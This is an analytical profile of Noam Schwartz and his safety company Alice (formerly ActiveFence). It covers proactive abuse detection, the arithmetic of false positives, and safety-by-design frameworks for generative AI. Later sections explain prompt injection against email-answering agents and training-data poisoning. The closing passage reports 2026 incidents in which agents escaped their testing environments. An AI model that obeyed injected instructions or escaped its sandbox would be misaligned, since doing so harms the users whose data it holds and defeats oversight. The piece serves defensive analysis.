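# Noam Schwartz on industry responsibility, safety by design and regulation of online harms

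## Who Noam Schwartz is and what his company sells

Noam Schwartz is the co-founder and chief executive of Alice, a company based in New York and Tel Aviv that sells abuse detection to online platforms and safety testing to AI developers. The company was called ActiveFence until January 2026. Schwartz has argued in essays, interviews and press statements that platforms should look for abuse before users report it, that AI companies should build protections into their products from the start, and that industry and governments should work out the rules together.

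Schwartz began his career as an intelligence officer in the Israeli military, working in research and counter-terrorism, and holds degrees in law and business from Bar-Ilan University, according to *Noam Schwartz*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI). He then founded and ran Tapdog, a competitive intelligence platform (software for monitoring rival businesses). SimilarWeb, which measures website traffic, bought Tapdog and made him a vice president of business and corporate development.

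Schwartz traces ActiveFence back to 2015. He told the Israeli business paper Globes in December 2021 (*#10 ActiveFence*) that he was spending time in a neonatal intensive care unit after the birth of his first daughter, and was mapping public Dropbox pages to find the internet's most popular links, when he came across a folder of paedophilic content. In 2018 he started the company with Alon Porat, Eyal Dykan and Iftach Orr. The founders did not know whether the big platforms were trying to deal with such content and failing, or not trying at all. Schwartz said, "There are amazing people at all the Internet companies, but they need help."

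The company stayed quiet until July 2021, when it announced $100 million in funding. *ActiveFence announces arrival with $100 million in funding* (Orbach, 2021) put the valuation at over $500 million, which the company did not confirm. Globes reported that by that December ActiveFence had 220 employees, several dozen clients and annual revenue of tens of millions of dollars, but no profit.

### What a trust and safety team does

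Trust and safety refers to the work of protecting a service's users from abuse by other people, and to the teams that do it. The abuse may be a romance scam, terrorist propaganda, a swarm of fake accounts or an adult approaching a child. Someone has to write the service's rules. A dating app, for instance, must decide whether asking a match for money is itself a violation, and how much evidence justifies closing the account. The team then has to apply those rules to far more material than its staff could read. Software scores posts as users upload them, and users report what the software misses. The team decides which scores are high enough for automatic removal and which cases go to a human moderator.

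Content moderation is the decision at the end of that process to keep a post or account up, label it or remove it. A user who loses an account may want a reason and a chance to appeal, and in some countries the law requires the platform to provide both. The team also compiles public reports on what it removed and tries to spot banned groups that return under a different spelling.

ActiveFence built tools for most of these steps. In 2021, according to Globes, it offered software for managing a platform's policies, a database of known harmful material that the software compared with new posts, and analysts who explained trends to the customer. The system could act on a post at the moment of publication or leave the decision to the customer's own moderators. On a sales page for a later product, ActiveOS, ActiveFence promised to help customers decide whether to grant an appeal and to suggest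 a message to the user who had made it. A platform that buys detection from ActiveFence still decides what its users may say, which matters for any argument about responsibility.

Large platforms build many of these tools themselves and buy the rest, partly because the work needs rare skills. ActiveFence advertises coverage of more than 100 languages, and a mid-sized gaming company is unlikely to employ anyone who reads extremist slang in most of them. Even Meta went to the consultancy Accenture for help monitoring content in languages other than English, according to Globes. A platform's staff also see mainly what happens on their own service, while ActiveFence's analysts watch other parts of the web, where people often plan abuse before they carry it out.

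Money is the other part of the explanation. In his 2023 ActiveFence blog post *Joining Forces*, Schwartz wrote that the industry faced growing demands from regulators and closer scrutiny of its budgets, and that teams should have good tools without building every one in-house. ActiveFence's *Media, News & Awards* lists a less flattering account, a Wired article about large technology companies that gave up their in-house teams and the startups that now sell them the same work "as a service". The two accounts are compatible, since a platform that has cut its own team has a smaller budget and a greater need for outside help.

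### From user posts to AI models

In 2023 ActiveFence bought two companies that made text classifiers, programs that read a message and estimate whether it is, for example, hate speech or a threat. It bought the first, Rewire, in March. Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, researchers from Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, had founded the London startup in 2021. According to Alice's *ActiveFence Acquires Rewire as it Builds the Next Generation of AI* (2023), Rewire specialised in repeatedly generating messages that a model got wrong and retraining the model on them. Because the new examples target the model's weak points, the method needs relatively little labelled data. A German nonprofit had used Rewire's tools to monitor antisemitic messages on Telegram.

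ActiveFence then acquired Spectrum Labs in September. Spectrum's customers, including Riot Games, Grindr and The Meet Group, strengthened ActiveFence's position in gaming and dating. Schwartz called it the largest deal the trust and safety industry had seen, and said the combined product would automatically cover 30% more areas of abuse.

Both acquisitions served the old business of checking what users post. But Rewire's loop closely resembles what Alice now sells to AI laboratories as red teaming, in which experts act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses.

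The company began turning to AI when ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* reports that the founders noticed criminals using the new tools to produce fraud and phishing on a larger scale, and saw that model developers needed a systematic way to examine how people could misuse their models. In May 2023, a company press release warned existing customers that generative AI was a new means of attack on platforms, and a blog post by Schwartz offered a safety framework to potential customers building AI products.

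The change was slow, and in March 2025 the company laid off 22 people, 7% of its workforce, according to the headlines collected in CTech's *ActiveFence*. It renamed itself Alice in January 2026. Noam Bar, a colleague of Schwartz's, gave the official reason in *Why We Became Alice* (2026). Bar wrote that the company had spent years protecting people from what other people made and shared, and that AI systems had now learned from that same material and could reproduce it in seconds. Schwartz gave the newspaper Calcalist a more commercial reason. According to the summary of that interview in Grove Ventures' *Alice Rebrands From ActiveFence to Become Core Safety Layer for AI*, written by one of his investors, large customers asked for the technology and revenue moved with them.

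A dataset called Rabbit Hole connects the two businesses. It holds attack patterns and harmful content that the company's analysts have collected from the open web since 2018, and Alice now draws its test cases for AI models from it, as SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) explains. Before a laboratory releases a model, Alice's researchers attack it with malicious prompts and tasks. Alice also sells guardrails to businesses that have put the model to use. These are filters and rules that check an AI system's inputs and outputs.

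On 25 August 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $140 million, doubling its total funding to $280 million. Apax Digital led the round and took a board seat, and Samsung and the cybersecurity company SentinelOne also took part. Schwartz had said in the January Calcalist interview that Alice did not need more money at the time.

Alice published no valuation, and the reported figures differ. Dina (2026) writes in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that Schwartz told Bloomberg the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, while Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million and Globes reported $800 million. Schwartz gave the highest figure and has the most reason to favour it, though he is also the only named source among them.

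In its own announcement, Alice (2026) reported annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current contracts) approaching $100 million, and growth of more than 500% in its AI business over two years. The company gave no starting figure for that growth, so the percentage does not show how much of its income still comes from moderating user posts. Its best-known claim is that it protects more than 3 billion people, which it already said in March 2023 as ActiveFence.

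### Customers and commercial interest

Alice names Google, Meta, TikTok and Amazon as platform customers, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers among AI laboratories. It says that it works with eight of the ten leading laboratories, but does not list them. The January 2026 release on the new name, *The “Secret Sauce” Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI*, adds Nvidia and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs under the heading "clients and partners", without separating the companies that pay Alice from those that work alongside it. Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models his researchers had tested, citing confidentiality, so outsiders have little means of checking how much difference the testing made.

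Schwartz has a conflict of interest because he sells to the companies whose duties he describes. Demand for his products rises both when the law becomes stricter and when companies voluntarily take on more safety work. His company's marketing explicitly ties its products to regulation. In July 2023 ActiveFence launched tools for the transparency reports required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, and the release quoted Schwartz praising the law for bringing "alignment and consistency". The company's sales page for DSA compliance warned of fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. More recently, Alice has also marketed products for compliance with the EU's AI Act.

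He gains either way, so the conflict of interest gives him no obvious reason to prefer either legislation or self-regulation. It matters more for his claims that the danger is growing and that companies cannot deal with it alone. The August 2026 announcement shows how the conflict can affect what Alice emphasizes. Alice and SiliconANGLE, which covered the announcement, cited different findings from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by more than 100 experts. Both findings can be true, but only the one Alice cited helps to sell guardrails. Alice cited the finding that attackers can still break well-defended models at a high rate. SiliconANGLE reported that such attacks have become harder to carry out, although users can still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

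### Where his views are on record

Schwartz's longest statements come from 2023. In *Tech companies, the media and regulators must come together*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Schwartz (2023) set out his view of how platforms and governments should cooperate. ActiveFence's author page, *Noam Schwartz*, lists five posts he wrote for the company blog, all from the same year. Most of his other statements appear in interviews, where a journalist chose what to print, or as quotations in press releases. He approved the press release quotations, but they are weaker evidence of what he thinks than an essay in which he has to argue the point.

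| Date | Text or occasion | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2021 | Globes article on the founding of ActiveFence | Interview |
| 30 June 2022 | CTech article on fighting online toxicity with technology | Interview |
| 10 January 2023 | World Economic Forum article on platforms and regulators (date of a reprint) | His own writing |
| 15 February 2023 | Blog post on emerging threats | His own writing |
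| 8 March 2023 | Release on the purchase of Rewire | Company statement quoting him |
| 1 May 2023 | Blog post on safety by design for generative AI | His own writing |
| 6 June 2023 | Blog post, *The Basic Right to be Safe Online* | His own writing |
| 10 July 2023 | Release on DSA transparency reports | Company statement quoting him |
| 19 July 2023 | Release on a partnership with Agora, a maker of live video and audio tools | Company statement quoting him |
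| 7 September 2023 | Blog post, *Joining Forces*, on Spectrum Labs | His own writing |
| 7 September 2023 | Release on the same purchase | Company statement quoting him |
| 6 December 2023 | Blog post on building or buying moderation tools | His own writing |
| January 2026 | Calcalist article on the new name | Interview |
| January 2026 | Release on the new name | Company statement quoting him |
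| 25 August 2026 | Bloomberg article on the funding round | Interview |
| 25 August 2026 | Announcement of the funding round | Company statement quoting him |

ActiveFence also lists several undated items, including a podcast with Kathryn Kosmides of Garbo on proactive and reactive approaches to online harm, an Information Age interview on proactive detection, and advice in Federal Times on how the US government could counter Russian disinformation about Ukraine. According to Alice, in 2026 he also spoke to NYSE Live about the new name and to The Information about OpenClaw, and commented on Moltbook, expressing concern about how easily people can manipulate AI agents.

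Colleagues wrote some texts that readers might mistake for Schwartz's. Bar wrote the essay on the name, and Inbal Goldberger, then ActiveFence's vice president of trust and safety, wrote a World Economic Forum article on combining AI with human intelligence. Schwartz's own article for the Forum appeared nine months before Britain's Online Safety Act became law, and he has published no essay of comparable scope on regulation since.

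## What platforms owe users: finding abuse before it is reported

Schwartz's case against waiting for user reports goes back to the folder he found in 2015. He told the story at more length in an undated podcast interview, Garbo's *The Business of Trust and Safety with Noam Schwartz*. He wrote to the chief executive of the cloud company hosting the files and about five minutes later got a reply saying the company was removing them.

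This was reactive moderation, in which a platform acts on harmful content after a user or an outsider reports it. The response could hardly have been faster, but it depended on a stranger opening the right folder. Schwartz learned from the company's trust and safety team that it had no proactive detection, which means searching for harmful content or planned abuse before anyone reports it. He recalled that the obstacle was "all kinds of privacy reasons".

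### The right to safety and the free tool

In *The Basic Right to be Safe Online*, which he posted on the ActiveFence blog on 6 June 2023, Schwartz wrote that every user has a right to be safe online and that moderation should not be a privilege of the teams that can afford it.

He did not argue for this right or say who has to honour it. Taken literally, it would give a user of a dating app with four employees the same claim to protection as a user of Instagram, though the app has almost no money to provide it. Schwartz's answer was to make moderation cheaper. With the post he launched a free version of ActiveOS, the company's software for handling flagged posts, together with ActiveScore, which estimates how likely a post is to be abusive. Managers could change a rule by dragging boxes on a screen, without an engineer.

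In its press release the next day, ActiveFence (2023) offered the tools free to any business but directed organisations with many users to its enterprise plans, without saying how many users that meant. Companies often use free versions to find paying customers, so the launch served ActiveFence's business as well as the principle. ActiveFence's product page, *ActiveOS*, still advertised a free version in August 2025.

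Others have since released safety tools. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* covered the 2025 launch of ROOST, a project for open safety tools that has support from some large platforms. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Even with these tools, a small platform has to pay someone to write its rules, review flagged posts and answer the people whose posts it took down.

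To support the launch, Schwartz wrote that his company, ActiveFence, had seen a 172% increase in the volume of AI-produced CSAM, and that AI had made writing disinformation 90% faster. Both figures are ActiveFence's own, from 2023, and he gave no method for either. The 172% figure first appeared in a May press release, Alice's *Generative AI is the new attack vector for platforms* (2023), which gives no underlying count and does not mention the 90% figure.

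The 172% figure probably came from a single forum. In Bloomberg News' *Predators Exploit AI Tools to Depict Abuse, Prompting Warnings* (2023), ActiveFence's head of child safety, Avi Jager, said that users of one forum had shared 68 sets of AI-generated abuse images in the first four months of 2023, compared with 25 posts in the last four months of 2022. An increase from 25 to 68 is exactly 172%, although neither Bloomberg nor the company made the connection. If the figure did come from this forum, it is a poor measure of the growth in such images across the internet.

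The warning proved more accurate than the number. In the same article, the chief legal officer of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said there had been no overwhelming surge yet. The centre's tipline then received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Part of that increase came from more AI companies reporting, and from companies reporting more kinds of incident, such as text prompts asking for abuse images.

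### Why Schwartz does not want to wait for reports

Schwartz argues that harm spreads while a platform waits. He told the technology site Information Age, in another undated interview, that the reach of harmful activity "can grow rapidly and fester" if nobody checks it. He gave the example of COVID-19 disinformation, which he wanted platforms to act on before it gained an audience. A report comes too late for at least one person, because somebody has to see the post to report it. PEN America, a free-expression group, and Consumer Reports made the same objection in PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* (2025), adding that targets of harassment often have to see the abuse repeatedly before anyone deals with it. Some material may never be reported at all, because people who trade abuse images in a private folder have no reason to report each other.

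Schwartz told Garbo that he had seen abusers discuss a loophole they had read about in a news article and exploit it before the company could close it. In cybersecurity, he said, researchers usually tell a company about a flaw and let it fix the problem before they publish.

He also argues for watching the places where people plan abuse. In the Garbo interview he described a new fraud scheme appearing on a dark web forum. If ActiveFence's analysts see it there, the company can look for the same scheme on a customer's platform before it costs a user money. He compared this to cybersecurity, where defenders once waited for someone to attack a server and now look for the attackers. In February 2023 ActiveFence said it had found the backup accounts of a terrorist network that was evading moderation, and had warned the platforms so that they could remove the network. The example shows how the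 method is meant to work, but it comes from the company that sells it.

A platform that knows about a scheme still needs software that can recognise it, and Schwartz thinks keyword filters are too crude for that. In CTech's *Context is King for ActiveFence when fighting bad content online* in 2022, he said that even talking about context was a big improvement for the industry. What he calls contextual AI takes account of a post's author, setting and intended audience as well as its words. A list of banned words would not distinguish a child asking a classmate "How old are you?" in a game chat from an adult's new account sending the same question to forty children in one afternoon.

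Thorn, a child-safety organisation that also sells moderation tools, offers some independent support for this in *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026). It discusses a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, about a quarter of whom reported some form of online sexual interaction. Thorn warns that such contact may develop over time but look to a moderator like one isolated violation. A system that judges each message separately would miss how the contact developed.

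Schwartz also thinks people need to teach the models. He told Information Age that ActiveFence hires local experts, who know a country's tropes and idioms, to advise its analysts and help train its systems. Models do need this help. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told PEN America in 2023 that he would trust ChatGPT to label obvious racism in English but not in Amharic. Models have improved a lot since then, but there is still far less text to train them on in Amharic than in English.

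Schwartz's colleague Inbal Goldberger went further than he did in *The solution to online abuse* (2022), proposing that analysts add what they learn on other sites to a detector's training data. Human experts would then review the difficult cases, and their corrections would go back into the training data. She predicted that this would eventually allow "near-perfect detection, at scale", but gave no measurements. Schwartz has been less confident about the technology, at least about what was already on the market. He told Garbo that false positives (harmless posts flagged as harmful) were very high and that accuracy was "not great".

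### What a small error rate does at scale

False positives are a bigger problem for proactive detection than for reports, because a proactive system has to check everything and nearly everything is harmless. Suppose users upload 10 million posts and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful posts correctly flags 9,500 and leaves 500 online. The number of wrong flags depends on how often it mistakes a harmless post for a harmful one.

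| | Wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts | Wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong flags | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 49% |

In its June 2023 release, ActiveFence claimed a false positive rate of "less than 1%" for ActiveOS without defining the term. In statistics, it means the share of harmless posts that a detector flags. A rate near 1% would match the first column, where more than nine flags in ten are wrong. People also use the term loosely for the share of flags that are wrong. In that sense, the same detector could make at most about 96 wrong flags alongside its 9,500 right ones, which would be extraordinary. The first reading allows about a thousand times as many harmless posts to be flagged as the second. The company also did not say which kinds of abuse or which languages the figure covered.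 Nor did it say how much abuse the software missed, which matters because a detector that flagged nothing would have a false positive rate of zero.

User reports help because they filter out many harmless posts before the detector runs. Suppose the detector checks only reported posts, and half of those are harmful. With the same 1% error rate, about 99% of its flags would be right. The real figure would be lower, since harmless posts that people bother to report are probably harder to judge.

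Schwartz partly agrees. He told Garbo that a new platform should start with a report button, even if a founder has to read the reports, and that this would solve most early problems. He also knows that users misuse the button, and that a single flag against a long-standing member may come from someone who dislikes their opinion. But he added that proactive detection makes such steps "kind of unnecessary", though the arithmetic is evidence against this.

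The effect of a wrong flag depends on what the platform does next. If moderators check every flag from the detector in the first column, they must read 109,400 posts to find 9,500 harmful ones. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it takes down up to 99,900 harmless posts. ActiveOS allows either approach, and a customer that raises the score needed for automatic removal wrongly removes fewer posts but misses more abuse.

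Users can appeal, but according to Alice's *DSA transparency compliance*, the company's advice to customers on appeals also comes from ActiveScore. A detector that misclassified a joke once may well do so again, so an appeal is of little use unless a person takes a fresh look.

The mistakes affect some users more than others. PEN America cites research in which classifiers were more likely to label harmless posts hateful if the posts were in African American English. Google's Jigsaw unit found that models rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the word "gay" had appeared so often in insults in the training data. Jigsaw had to retrain its model with many positive examples.

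Research from 2023 and 2024 that PEN America cites found that large language models detected abuse significantly more accurately than earlier systems, especially in Standard American English. They were more accurate still when they could see a whole conversation, which supports Schwartz's point about context. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes, though the old results cannot show how many fewer.

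Better models will not remove every dispute, because people disagree about what counts as abuse. In a 2021 study, participants disagreed on the toxicity of 85% of the comments they read. Some shocking material is also worth seeing. According to a press item collected by ActiveFence, Schwartz thought TikTok had played a positive role after the Hamas attack of October 2023 by spreading clips from Israel. He said people would not otherwise have believed the scale of what had happened. A strict filter for graphic violence could have removed those clips.

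### Filters that users control

Under PEN America's proposal, platforms would still detect abuse proactively, but a wrong flag would do much less harm. A filter would check incoming replies and messages and move likely abuse into a separate folder, as email services do with spam. The target could look through the folder, ask a friend to do it, or ignore it, and could adjust how strict the filter is. Everyone else would still see the post, so a mistake would hide it from only one person.

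Some platforms already offer parts of this. Reddit's harassment filter lets community moderators choose between catching more harassment and making fewer mistakes. Reddit told PEN America in March 2025 that 72% of its largest communities used the filter, and Twitch said that 80% of channels used its equivalent tools. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how widely the tools are used, not how accurate they are. In a 2023 study, a slim majority of participants (52%) preferred personal controls over platform-wide moderation of harassment.

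Personal filters cannot prevent every harm. Roth distinguishes harm that depends on the target seeing a post, such as an insult, from harm that happens anyway. If someone publishes a woman's home address, hiding the post from her does not protect her from the people who can still read it. CSAM is an even clearer case, because the people who open a folder of it want to see it. PEN America therefore wants platforms to keep moderating for everyone in addition to offering personal filters, and criticises Meta for cutting back its automated moderation in early 2025 and relying more on user reports. Schwartz's argument is strongest for the second kind of harm, where the victim may never see the content and a platform cannot leave filtering to each user.

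### Privacy, encryption and watching people elsewhere

Looking for that material means inspecting the files and messages of people nobody has accused of anything. Schwartz raised this issue in his January 2023 World Economic Forum article when he asked what makes detection ethical. He asked what limits privacy and encryption place on proactive detection, and when it is enough to wait for users to flag content. He also asked how an algorithm can distinguish a knife in a cooking show from one in an attack, whether platforms should also detect links to harmful material elsewhere, and how to balance users' safety against moderators' wellbeing.

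Schwartz answers some of these questions in his interviews and products. He addresses the problem of the knife with contextual AI and local experts. He told Garbo that moderators should see as little harmful material as possible and never have to review the same kind twice, and ActiveOS can blur disturbing images. He clearly prefers proactive detection to waiting for reports, but he has not said for which kinds of content a report is enough.

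Schwartz has not said how he would reconcile proactive detection with privacy and encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the service cannot run a detector over the text. It could check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them, but then the phone inspects private conversations for the company, which is much of what people use encryption to avoid. It could look only at behaviour, using signals PEN America lists, such as how new an account is, how much it sends at once and how many people have blocked it. A service may be able to see these without reading messages. Or it could wait for the recipient to report a message and hand over the text, which is reactive moderation again. Schwartz recalled being shocked that the cloud company in 2015 had no proactive tools, but he did not explain why its privacy reasons were bad.

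A separate objection to watching people on other sites is that someone whose words end up in a vendor's database may have broken no rule on any customer's platform, and has no obvious way to find out or to correct a mistake. For its May 2023 research, ActiveFence investigated what it called hidden communities, including a closed forum for child predators. Few people would object to that, but the case for monitoring is weaker with extremism or disinformation, where much of the talk is legal and a journalist or researcher reading a channel can look like a member. Schwartz's question about links concerns content that users can reach from a platform. He did not ask what a company may record about people elsewhere, how long it may keep the record, or whether a platform should ban someone for what they said on another site.

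## What AI companies owe users: safety built in from the start

Social networks deal mostly with abuse that other people write. AI developers can act earlier, because they choose what a model learns from and can test its answers before the public sees them. Schwartz wants AI companies to prevent harm early by building protections into a product while designing it, an approach he calls safety by design.

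### Where safety by design comes from

Safety by design is older than generative AI. Brookings TechStream's *Using ‘safety by design’ to address online harms* traces it to privacy by design and security by design. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's information and privacy commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed privacy by design, under which a service protects personal data by default so users do not have to find the right setting. Under security by design, engineers expect attacks and give people access only to the systems they need. In 2018 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began working with industry on the first standards to apply these ideas to how people treat each other online. Lawmakers elsewhere have since taken up parts of this approach.

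Much of a product team's safety work concerns default settings. A new account might start with personal details hidden, autoplay off and limits on who can send it messages, and the user could then loosen these. A default that blocks messages from strangers works even if a child never reports anything. According to Brookings TechStream, two-thirds of children in the UK say they have experienced online harassment or predatory behaviour, but fewer than 20% report it.

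Safety staff also have to join product development earlier. At a World Economic Forum session recorded in Digital Watch's *WEF Business Engagement Session* (2025), TikTok's Valiant Richey said that product teams sometimes build things without the safety team, which can cause problems. He said that during the development of AI Alive, a feature that turns photos into videos, the safety team planned checks for each step and added labels telling viewers that AI had made the video. Vinicius Fortuna, a Google engineer, pointed out that few engineers or product managers, the people who build the products, had come to the event.

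### The four parts of the 2023 framework

Schwartz applied the idea to AI in a blog post of 1 May 2023, Alice's *Generative AI Safety by Design Framework* (2023). The company has since edited the post. The copy on Alice's website includes a definition of safety by design and a promise of lower costs and less "regulatory exposure", but the older ActiveFence copy has neither. The older copy is the better guide to what Schwartz wrote. In it, he proposes a framework for self-regulation with four parts: training data, prompts, outputs and red teaming.

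Schwartz's main worry about the text and images used to train models was sabotage. An attacker can plant material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the model learns something false or misbehaves when given a certain cue. The data may also contain misinformation, bias and abuse that nobody planted. Schwartz asked developers to select and curate their data carefully. In practice, that would mean recording where the data came from, looking for signs of tampering and filtering out harmful material before training. He did not say how much to filter, or who should decide whether a disputed claim is misinformation. Filtering may also leave a model unable to recognise a slur it has never seen. He explicitly set aside the question of who owns the data.

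A cleverly worded prompt (the instructions a person gives a model) can get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Schwartz noted that developers were already adding safeguards. The simplest is a filter that checks each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model. He did not discuss what a developer should do about the filter's mistakes. In *OVERT*, Cheng et al. tested leading image generators with 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful, and found that the models commonly refused them across several categories.

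A prompt filter can also miss harm that begins with an innocent question. Gibson (2026) reported in *Your AI didn't generate the deepfake*, written for Alice, that leading chatbots could steer people who asked everyday questions about deepfakes towards tools for making non-consensual sexual images. The users had not explicitly asked for anything harmful, so a developer would have had to check the chatbots' answers to catch this.

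Drawing on his old business, Schwartz wanted AI companies to treat what their models produce "with the same scrutiny and care as we do for human-generated content", and to borrow methods from the trust and safety teams of social media companies. A developer might run each answer through a classifier and block any that break its rules. This has an advantage over moderating posts, because the company can stop a harmful answer before anyone sees it. But chatbot conversations are private, so a harmful answer that gets through will go unreported if the user wanted it. The borrowed methods will also flag some harmless answers by mistake, as they do with posts.

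Giving AI output the same scrutiny as human posts may be too little. An AI company has less excuse for a harmful answer than a platform has for a stranger's post, because the company's own product generated the answer. But plenty of legitimate work involves ugly material. A novelist may want a convincing villain, and a moderator may need a model to explain a slur. Schwartz gave no standard for separating these uses from abuse, and the comparison with human posts doesn't provide one, because platforms disagree about what to remove.

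Red teaming is the part closest to what his company sells. After each round of attacks, the developer retrains the model or adjusts its filters, and the testers try again. Schwartz called for an "intelligence-led approach", which suggests testers who know how real fraudsters and extremists work. He did not say whether those testers should come from outside the company, what result should stop a release, or whether the public should see the findings. He also did not say how much testing is enough, so a developer could have two employees attack a model for an afternoon and truthfully say it had done red teaming.

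Schwartz acknowledged that the framework was "not a silver bullet solution" for every model and presented it as groundwork for a discussion, which is a reasonable aim for a blog post. But almost any AI company could claim to follow all four parts as he wrote them, and companies can only enforce rules on each other if they can tell when somebody has broken one.

Schwartz's framework also departs from the older meaning of safety by design. It includes nothing about default settings or user controls, and two of its four parts, the checks on prompts and outputs, can be added around a model that another company has already trained. Alice's business customers use guardrails this way. A team that plans such filters before launch makes them part of its product's design, but the filters do not change what the model has learned.

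### Thorn's principles for child safety

A year later, Thorn published principles it had written with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit, and several technology companies. The principles cover only the sexual abuse of children, but are much more specific. According to Thorn (2024), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four smaller companies committed to them in April 2024, and the image-generation company Invoke joined in July. The principles divide the work into three stages.

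| Stage | Main commitments | Nearest part of Schwartz's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Remove CSAM from training data and report it; test the model repeatedly for its ability to produce abuse images; make AI-generated images identifiable | Training data and red teaming |
| Deploy | Assess models before hosting them; combat abusive content and conduct; let users report problems; tell other developers what safety work the company has done | Prompts, outputs and red teaming |
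| Maintain | Remove abusive models and "nudify" services from platforms and search results; keep protections up to date; invest in research | None, though Schwartz expected threats to keep changing |

Thorn is much more specific, for example in its guidance on training data. Removing CSAM is not enough, because some models trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two to produce new abuse images. Thorn therefore asks developers to address the risk of having both in the same training data.

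Thorn also separates two kinds of testing that Schwartz treated as one. In its *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), red teaming means stress-testing a system to find its flaws, while a safety assessment checks whether a model meets a criterion fixed in advance. Failing a safety assessment gives a developer a reason to delay the model's release. Testing for this kind of harm is unusually difficult because in many countries it is a crime to produce CSAM even for a test, and Thorn tells companies to stay within the law.

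The companies also promised to publish their progress. At the 2025 session, three of them described what they were doing. Jeff Collins of Amazon Web Services said the company offered customers input and output filters and searched for known CSAM by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already identified as abuse. Hash matching does little against a newly generated image, because nobody has its fingerprint yet. OpenAI's Rafaela Nicolazzi said outside experts red teamed its models and the company published system cards, which describe how it tested a model. Meta's Peter Stern said the company had consulted more than 120 experts in 34 countries about labels for AI content. OpenAI's later tool for detecting CSAM also fits Thorn's third stage.

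These accounts show that the companies are doing some of the work, but a conference panel is a poor substitute for the documentation they promised. To judge progress, outsiders would need to know how often each model still produces abuse material under testing and whether that rate is falling.

### Agents that can act

In 2023 Schwartz was mainly concerned with what a model might write or draw. His later interviews deal more with agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The host's notes for Mutual Connections' 2025 podcast *Guarding the AI Frontier, in conversation with Noam Schwartz* mention guardrails for agents on platforms like Salesforce and advice to executives about including safety from day one. The notes for a May 2026 podcast, *Noam Schwartz, Alice CEO & Co-Founder on Securing AI Systems at Scale*, go further, describing how a company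 must manage the model, its content and the agent's behaviour together. The shows, rather than Schwartz, worded both sets of notes.

In an interview at a San Francisco conference, which became the basis for WorkOS's *AI is both weapon and target* (2026), Schwartz said a product needs protection when it is already in use, receives data from people the company has no reason to trust, has access to personal information, and can operate other software. "This is where you call us," he said. WorkOS, which makes software for businesses, said this describes basically every agent on the market.

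An agent that answers a shop's email would qualify, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and sends replies. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger could put instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them and reveal a customer's address. Schwartz compared this to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. As WorkOS explains, language models receive the company's instructions and the stranger's message together, and have no reliable way to tell them apart.

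Max Corbridge, who runs another security company, Secure Agentics, made a similar argument in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026). He said the leading AI laboratories themselves describe prompt injection as effectively unsolvable. Like Schwartz, Corbridge sells protection against it, so both have a commercial interest in the claim. But if the claim is right, a company that deploys an agent cannot wait for the developer to remove the flaw.

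That company may not need to buy anything. The risk Schwartz describes comes from a combination of abilities, so the company can take one away from its agent. It could have an employee approve each reply, or let the agent see only the orders of the customer who wrote the message. Either change makes the agent less convenient but limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

According to Dina, Schwartz said in August 2026 that there are infinite ways to break an AI and that nobody can defend against something they have never seen. He was explaining the value of Alice's archive of past attacks. But if there are infinite ways to break an AI, any archive can contain only a small part of them, so his argument is at least as good a reason to restrict what agents can do as to keep an archive.

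### How much responsibility stays with the developer

Alice's business customers are deployers, companies that build another firm's AI model into their own products or operations. Dina writes that these companies set their own policies on top of the model developer's guardrails, run simulated attacks on their systems, and monitor inputs and outputs.

There is a good case for giving deployers this job. A pharmacy's chatbot has to discuss drug doses that a chatbot in a children's game should never mention, so the developer of the underlying model cannot write one rule that suits both. Schwartz also told WorkOS that he expected businesses to stop relying on a single model and choose among several according to the task, cost and risk. Such a business would need its own rules, since each developer's protections would cover only part of the business's product.

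But the arrangement can also shift the burden to customers who are poorly equipped to handle it. Most deployers cannot inspect a model's training data, and a small business may not know to look for weaknesses. If a thousand businesses use a model with the same weakness, each has to discover it and pay for a filter, though the developer might have fixed it once for all of them. Alice benefits because every deployer is a potential customer.

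The developer's work still makes a large difference. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that leading models vary widely in how safely they behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. A deployer can add filters to an unsafe model but starts from a worse position than a competitor that chose a safer model.

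The incidents of summer 2026 also suggest that responsibility lies with developers. Agents built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta left their testing environments and reached outside organisations. Schwartz blamed human error and inadequate guardrails, while some cybersecurity experts blamed the developers' sloppy safeguards. Either way, a business customer's policy could not have contained an agent that escaped during a test.

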